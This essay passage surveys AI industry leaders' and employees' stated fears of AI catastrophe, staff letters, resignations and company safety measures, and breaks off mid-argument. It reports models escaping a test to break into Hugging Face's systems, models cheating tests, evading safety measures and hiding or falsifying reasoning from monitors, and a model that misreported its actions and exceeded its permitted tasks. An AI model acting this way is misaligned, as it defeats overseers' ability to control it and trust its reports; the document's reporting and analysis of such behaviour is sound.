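Amodei's probability estimate has hardly changed, since he already gave a range of 10% to 25% in 2023, but he came to see the danger as nearer and changed what he wanted done about it. In January 2026 he published an essay of nearly 20,000 words that judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but that this did not mean halting training or technical progress, according to the quotations in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve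 Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

Altman, who had rejected the pause in 2023, moved further. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Days later he told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and that week Altman said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026)).

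Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they could scale up models that reason step by step. He writes that they stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime and wondering how to alert people. He published this account three years later, so it is weaker evidence of his worries in 2023 than a diary from that time would be. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed limits for the whole industry.

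Hassabis has long argued that global coordination becomes more essential as superhuman AI gets closer (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in a lecture at Oxford that the chance of AI killing everyone on the planet is more than zero. He called for a slowdown but thought it unlikely because so many companies and countries are competing (Kauno diena's *DI artėja prie Nobelio premijos lygio*).

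Most of these leaders want a slowdown that applies to everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that they were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. Leaders who are really afraid could make this request, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful one, but the request also requires no sacrifice from their companies until somebody acts on it.

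### The dissent at Meta

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has taken the other side. In July 2026 he told the *New York Times* that the talk from rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz*. Knapp (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* that Zuckerberg considered it impossible for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everybody at once.

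Two weeks later Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto. Griffin and Wagner show in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that his main fear is the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. His position is quite different from that of LeCun, who gives a p(doom) of zero. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* that Zuckerberg acknowledged that increasingly autonomous systems could escape human control, and proposed keeping several competing AI systems as checks on one another. Both he and Amodei fear a future that people can no longer steer. Zuckerberg expects wide distribution of AI to prevent this, but someone worried about catastrophe would reply that several uncontrolled systems are no safer than one.

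His own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, departed from the company's official line by signing the staff letter of July 2026 and warning of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

### Letters and resignations, 2024 to 2026

Staff had begun to organise two years before that letter. In June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and argued that confidentiality agreements stopped the people who knew most from speaking out. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish staff who go public when those channels fail. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still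 worked at OpenAI.

The letter followed a run of departures. Sutskever and Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, both left in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products. According to Holod, Axios had counted at least ten people by June 2025 who had left leading companies over the dangers of AI. In February 2026 a researcher left Anthropic partly to write poetry, and another left OpenAI citing ethical concerns (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)). "Ethical concerns" can mean many things besides extinction, and most people who leave a company never explain why in public, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many people left out of fear.

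The largest public statement by staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The signatories saw a real risk that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress so much that nobody could understand or control the result. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing that research if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

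The signatories included Amodei, four other co-founders of Anthropic, Pachocki, Zhao, Legg and Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter the same day. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Altman did not sign (Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*), but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures a few days after publication.

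### What share of staff signed

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for company names on the evening of 28 July and divided the results by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The last column below is based on the assumption that half of each company's employees do technical work and that only those employees signed.

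| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share of technical staff, if half are technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8% |

If later signatures came from the companies in the same proportions as earlier ones, the final list covers about 11% of Anthropic's staff, 4% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The headcounts are rough because anyone can claim an employer on LinkedIn and its figures may lag behind hiring.

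These percentages don't measure how many employees fear an AI catastrophe, because employees may agree with a letter and still not sign it if they missed it, dislike petitions or worry about their careers. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At that point, 267 of 1,134 signatories, or 24%, had withheld their names. So even with the company's official support, many employees did not want the public to know they had signed.

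The letter did not mention extinction. Thezvi wishes it had, but thinks the omission let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Signatories expressed widely differing views in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and must coordinate "to survive". The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he preferred a plan to a panic.

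An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and five times as likely as a Google DeepMind employee. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and the company attracts people who share their concern, which helps explain the difference. An employee's company may also have influenced the decision directly, since Anthropic's chief executive was on the list and Google's was not. Thezvi noted that xAI, by then part of Musk's company SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the list, although Musk's estimate of the risk is among the higher ones given by chief executives.

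### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after the letter. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under such pressure but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

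Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". In the same passage, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he denied that the talk of danger was a marketing stunt. He is one witness with strong opinions, and he did not name the people he meant.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him putting the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade" and admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He later said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves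 itself.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. But that question had no deadline, and the researchers' median for the next hundred years was 5%. Hubinger's probability is at least twice that for a period a tenth as long, and he was speaking only of extinction.

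Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The July signatures fit this remark, since five of Anthropic's co-founders signed but only about a tenth of its staff. However, thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on well-known people, who also have less to fear from their employer. Senior employees may be more worried because they see more of the unreleased research. They may also have joined early, when the company was small and drew mainly people who were already worried.

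### What staff tell journalists

Journalists have also reported the views of anonymous sources. After the break-in at Hugging Face, one told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). On 24 November, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

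The sources gave her two technical reasons. First, developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Second, developers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

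Two dozen people would be about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 employees LinkedIn lists for the two companies, and some of the sources may not work at either. Alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so "many employees" is the sources' impression rather than a count. Mills's report is better evidence that the disagreement inside the companies is serious, because sources on both sides described it and neither company denied it. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

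Several employees also told Mills that executives did not understand how severe the risks had become, and that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if executives worry a great deal about a future superintelligence but think present models are manageable, while the people who test those models are alarmed by them. Marks was also speaking of Anthropic's senior staff in general, not only its executives. An anonymous survey that recorded each respondent's rank would show whether concern rises with seniority, but neither company has published one.

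### Is the talk marketing?

Critics have doubted the industry's motives since 2023. That October, Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Also that month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Axios reported that after Coxon's resignation, many commentators saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale.

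Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as the two companies approached their stock market listings. Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton argued in an interview for NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that stories of extinction make AI look all-powerful, which helps companies that need immense investment. He also made the common complaint that such stories distract from present harms.

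These critics are making two separate accusations, and each predicts something different from what sincere fear would.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings start once there is a product, sound graver in public than in private, and avoid admitting that the company cannot control its own models |
| A bid for favourable rules | Warnings come with proposals that would burden rivals more than the company itself |
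| Sincere fear | Warnings start before there is money in them, sound at least as grave in private, and lead some people to give up jobs or income |

The timing of the earliest statements suggests that advertising is not the whole explanation. Legg had almost nothing to sell in 2011, and Altman had no AI company when he wrote his blog post. Coxon left the industry weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion. The 267 people who signed anonymously on the first day gained no publicity, and neither did the people who spoke to Mills. If Coxon is right that executives sound more frightened in private, an advertising campaign would produce the opposite pattern. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan would also be poor advertising. Hall herself later pleaded with investors not to put money into Anthropic.

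Still, warnings and sales pitches often appear together. The Next Web noted that on the day Pachocki published his essay, another post on OpenAI's website announced that the company's researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked. When Anthropic withheld its model Mythos as too dangerous in April 2026, Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that the decision could pay off in the long run. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a statement of his company's position in the market. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion in April to nearly $2 trillion by September, so the warnings evidently did not frighten investors away. They may not have attracted investors either, because the company's models and revenue were also improving fast.

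Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price for the first time on the morning that Mills's report appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. This is some evidence that the warnings are not advertising, which should have raised the price. The evidence is weak because share prices move for many reasons, and the chip maker Nvidia had also made news the day before.

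The accusation about regulation has more support. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI helped word a letter asking the government to act. Huxiu reports that some academics and practitioners suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour. Willison relates that in the same month Amodei called for a crackdown on the industrial-scale copying of American models through their outputs and warned about authoritarian governments building stronger AI. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic denies that it stirs up alarm to influence regulation and says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run.

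But the companies have not supported every kind of regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Dekeyser thinks that the companies would rather regulate themselves than have governments supervise them, which is nearly the opposite of what Ng and LeCun accused them of. The companies' behaviour is consistent with wanting rules they helped to write. A company that truly feared a catastrophe might want the same, so the proposals alone can't show what its leaders believe.

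Financial interests can also shape company leaders' reassurances about AI. The Week's *Meta* collects criticism of Zuckerberg's manifesto, including Dave Lee's argument in Bloomberg that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it has failed to build a competitive one. A company that trails the leaders benefits if governments leave AI open and unregulated, just as a leader may benefit from strict rules. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's fears because of his financial interest would have to dismiss Zuckerberg's optimism for the same reason.

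The evidence suggests that many people at the frontier companies sincerely believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and that commercial interests influence when their employers talk about it and which remedies they propose. Their sincerity doesn't make their forecasts accurate. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and people who joined a company because they feared superintelligence are a selected group, as are the safety leaders whose median estimate was 25%.

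Coxon and Marks both described the belief that if one company stopped, a less responsible competitor would build the technology. This belief suits the companies best. It allows an employee who expects a one-in-ten chance of extinction to keep a well-paid job building the technology without feeling guilty. Staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each believe this about the other two companies.

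## What AI companies do about the risk

A company whose leaders fear an AI catastrophe can hire safety researchers, give them computing power, hold back models it cannot control and support laws that would bind it. Each of these steps costs money or slows the company down, so they are better evidence that it takes the risk seriously than a signature on an open letter. They are also harder to observe, because companies make most of the relevant decisions internally.

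### Safety staff

Frontier AI companies do not regularly publish how many people work on safety, so most figures come from former employees and outside estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI employed more than 1,000 people at the time, so the group had shrunk from at most 3% of the staff to at most 1.6%. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. In July 2026 LinkedIn listed five times that many employees for Anthropic.

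Any such share depends on what counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and an observer starts with the strictest definition and adds one kind of work at a time.

| Kind of work added | People | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on aligning and controlling future systems | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 50 | 150 | 3% |
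| Protecting models from theft and watching for misuse | 250 | 400 | 8% |
| Training current models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 350 | 750 | 15% |
| Safety policy, legal work and child protection | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |

The company could advertise that a fifth of its staff work on safety, and a critic could reply that the 100 researchers working on the problem that might end humanity are only 2% of staff, or 4% of the 2,500 technical employees. The 350 people who train current models are the hardest to classify. Their work may help with alignment, but a model that follows instructions is also easier to sell, so the company would employ most of them even if nobody there feared a catastrophe.

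The number of safety staff also doesn't show how much authority they have. A team of ten that can stop a release may achieve more than a hundred people who can only advise. The *New York Times* found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

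### Computing power and the 20% pledge

Researchers who test and modify large models need the same scarce chips as the people who train them, so how a company divides its computing power shows its priorities better than its organisation chart does. OpenAI made the most specific promise about this in July 2023, when it set up a team under Sutskever and Leike to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

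The last three words matter because companies keep buying chips. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power, uses them in the first year and then triples its use every year. If it gives 20 of those first 100 units to alignment over four years, the share of everything it uses is

$$\frac{20}{100+300+900+2700} = 0.5\%$$

Whatever OpenAI's actual growth rate, the promise did not mean a fifth of the company's computing for four years.

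The team did not get even the smaller amount, according to its former members. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting 20%. Staff had not known whether the 20% would come as 5% a year or mostly in the fourth year. OpenAI ended the team after ten months, so it did not carry out the plan it had announced under either schedule.

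Spending on safety is also hard to trace. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. Anthropic has since made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The fund equals about 0.002% of that sum, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the companies also pay for their own safety work and the computing deals run for years.

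Twenty-five researchers, among them Hinton and Bengio, proposed in the journal *Science* in 2024 that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Outsiders can't check how close any company comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon resigned, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", as Singh reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Because Amodei gives no number, both statements could be true of Anthropic's budget.

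### The share of papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period. The proposal in *Science* gave a similar figure, 1% to 3%.

The Observatory defined safety broadly, including subjects such as bias, privacy and reliability. If 30,000 articles are 2%, the whole field produced about 1.5 million. If only one in ten safety articles dealt with loss of control or AI-made weapons, 3,000 articles, or 0.2% of the field, would be relevant to a catastrophe. The one in ten is a guess, but a narrow definition clearly gives a figure several times smaller than 2%.

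Most of these articles come from universities, so the share describes the research field more than the industry. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found 80 safety papers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic between January 2022 and July 2024. A company may do safety research that it doesn't publish, for instance because describing how a model evaded its monitors could help someone repeat it. As frontier companies publish less about how they improve their models, the safety share of their papers can rise without anyone doing more safety work.

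### Outside gradings

Two non-profits have tried to combine such evidence into grades. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on about three dozen indicators, including their testing and their plans for controlling superintelligence. SaferAI, a French organisation, scores how well companies identify, measure and manage risks, as a percentage of what it would consider good practice.

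| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

Both organisations rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but neither finds that any company does well. They disagree about whether Google DeepMind is clearly better than Meta or slightly worse, so small differences in rank should carry little weight. No company got more than a D in either edition of the Future of Life Institute's index for existential safety, the category closest to AI catastrophe.

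Graders work mainly from documents and voluntary questionnaires, so a company that publishes a careful plan and ignores it may score higher than one that works carefully but writes little down. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, which would make it awkward to give a high grade to a company trying to build it. Grades also go out of date. When the panel graded Anthropic in December 2025, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but it withdrew that promise two months later.

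### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks rely on testing each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Most of the large American companies had published a framework by February 2025. xAI had only a draft, and later missed its own deadline for the final version.

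The frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than before, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The model's filters also refuse some legitimate questions from biologists, so the company loses customers.

The 2023 policy made a firmer promise that Anthropic would not train or release a model above a given level of risk without the required protections. Anthropic might therefore have had to stop while its competitors carried on (Exame, *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'*, 2026). In February 2026 the third version of the policy dropped this unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while others raced ahead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks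 the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic argues that keeping a promise to stop alone would have given the lead to less careful companies, and that the promise would have been worthless if broken. The first argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and gained a reputation for it. A company's commitment to make a sacrifice is informative only if the company follows through when the time comes.

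Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, thinks Anthropic's safety policy was misdirected from the start. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she calls the old promises a "veneer of safety" and says Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harms such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors.

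OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months earlier. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. But under this clause one careless rival can lower the standard for everybody, which the Seoul promises were supposed to prevent.

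### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computers, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. "Super Intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, not superintelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call AI by the new name.

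The text fits on one page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that it describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
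4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

A model with a wrong goal that tried to leave its test environment would have to get past the first layer, and people with no stake in its release would hear about the failure. That would improve on what happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". David Sacks, his adviser on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reported.

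The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor should test, what counts as failing, or whether a company that fails has to stop anything. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial audits, but financial auditors have detailed rules to apply and can lose their licences. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may do it.

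On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the same deadlines. Hiring an auditor on time will be easy to confirm, but a published report that finds fault with a model, followed by a delay, would be much better evidence that the system works.

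### Models held back

Delaying a finished model costs revenue and gives competitors time, so it is among the clearest signs that a company takes a danger seriously. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave cybersecurity companies access first so they could repair the software, according to thezvi's *AI #163*. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in a similarly limited way, according to thezvi's *AI #164*.

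These decisions were responsible, but the danger was large-scale hacking, which falls well short of an AI catastrophe. They also cost less than it might seem, because Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by April without Mythos, and a restricted release still brings in customers. The company doesn't choose every restriction itself. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's next model, Fable, and it had lifted the restrictions by early July, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

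OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned alignment more directly. On 28 September 2026, the company announced that it would not release the model in October as planned. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's confirmation in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

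A week earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*. Pausing training leaves expensive chips idle unless the company finds other work for them. Unlike delaying a release, it also addresses the risk that a model escapes control and does harm before any customer uses it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users. If the company sets a lower bar for models it uses internally, delaying a release protects customers more than it protects everyone else.

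The announcement also benefited OpenAI. It came the day before the White House meeting, while officials and journalists were asking whether the company could control its models. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new product to sell, and a spokesperson said further models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The delay therefore cost OpenAI some weeks of sales of a slightly better model. Holding back a model that customers badly want while a competitor sells an equivalent would be a greater sacrifice.

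But in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Outsiders rarely learn of a rushed test that turned out well, or of a safety delay that a company blames on a technical problem, so the known cases are not a representative sample of either.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei's essay of 12 September called for slowing AI development without halting it, and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access employees have, so that they could inspect training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with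 authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it. He also suggested a "speed limit" on how fast AI may improve AI.

He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, since models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act by themselves, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do both. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

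Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised the same that day. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The first step lets outsiders see how fast Anthropic is going but does not slow it. The steps that would slow it depend on rivals, competition law and foreign governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and supports tighter limits on chip sales to China.

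Inspection could still matter a great deal, because no company will accept a limit unless it can see its competitors obeying it. Evaluators are more useful when they publish their disagreements with the companies that host them instead of only signing off. According to thezvi, METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the current risk is low.

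### Laws and political money

Anthropic had asked for federal regulation for years. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could use evidence from an independent evaluator to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. The bill would also have overridden parts of state law. Calvin thought some of its wording was an attempt to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and that the draft made it enormously hard for the government to act.

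Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wants Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard, and that the wording would change to clarify the states' role. He said the draft left out the ideas in Amodei's essay partly because they were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that a draft sets the terms of a negotiation, so a company that opens with a compromise has already given up the stronger version.

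OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes outside audits and evaluations for severe risks. An expert's commentary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint lists duties without saying that the most important ones cannot work until others are in place. Such gaps can be honest oversights, but they also let a company support regulation in general while the parts that would bind it remain unworkable.

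Campaign donations show more clearly what rules the industry wants. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave personally. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. On these early figures, the side against strict rules had more than nine times as much money as the side for safeguards.

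This spending does not measure fear of extinction either. Meta has reasons unrelated to superintelligence to care about state elections, such as data centres and children's use of social media. Anthropic may benefit from rules that smaller competitors find harder to meet. But the two sides spent money to get opposite outcomes on safety regulation, so at least one was not simply following the industry's common interest. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the November elections had favoured candidates who back regulation, so the side that spent more apparently did not prevail.

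Trump, who opposes new regulation, had called talk of danger to humanity a "hoax" that helps China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). A company that lobbied for binding rules therefore took some political risk, even if it also hoped to shape them.

### The argument for staying in front

The belief that Coxon and Marks described, that if a careful company stopped, a less careful one would take its place, complicates nearly every choice above. Anthropic exists because of this argument, and its founders held that safety research needs the most advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes how Hubinger's team built a version of Claude with a secret goal in 2023 to find out whether standard training would remove the deception, an experiment that required a capable model. Amodei adds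 that a successful careful company starts a "race to the top", in which others have to compete on safety.

Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever the careful company does.
2. The companies in front have much more influence over how safe it is than anyone else.
3. The careful company really is more careful than whoever would replace it.
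4. Its presence does not speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefit.
5. It will give up speed when safety requires it.

The third and fourth premises pull against each other, and a small calculation shows how. Let *d* be the probability of catastrophe if a careless company leads, *c* the probability if the careful one leads, and *q* the chance that the careful company gets the lead if it competes. Competing also shortens the time available for safety research, which multiplies the risk by some factor *s*. Joining the race reduces the danger only if

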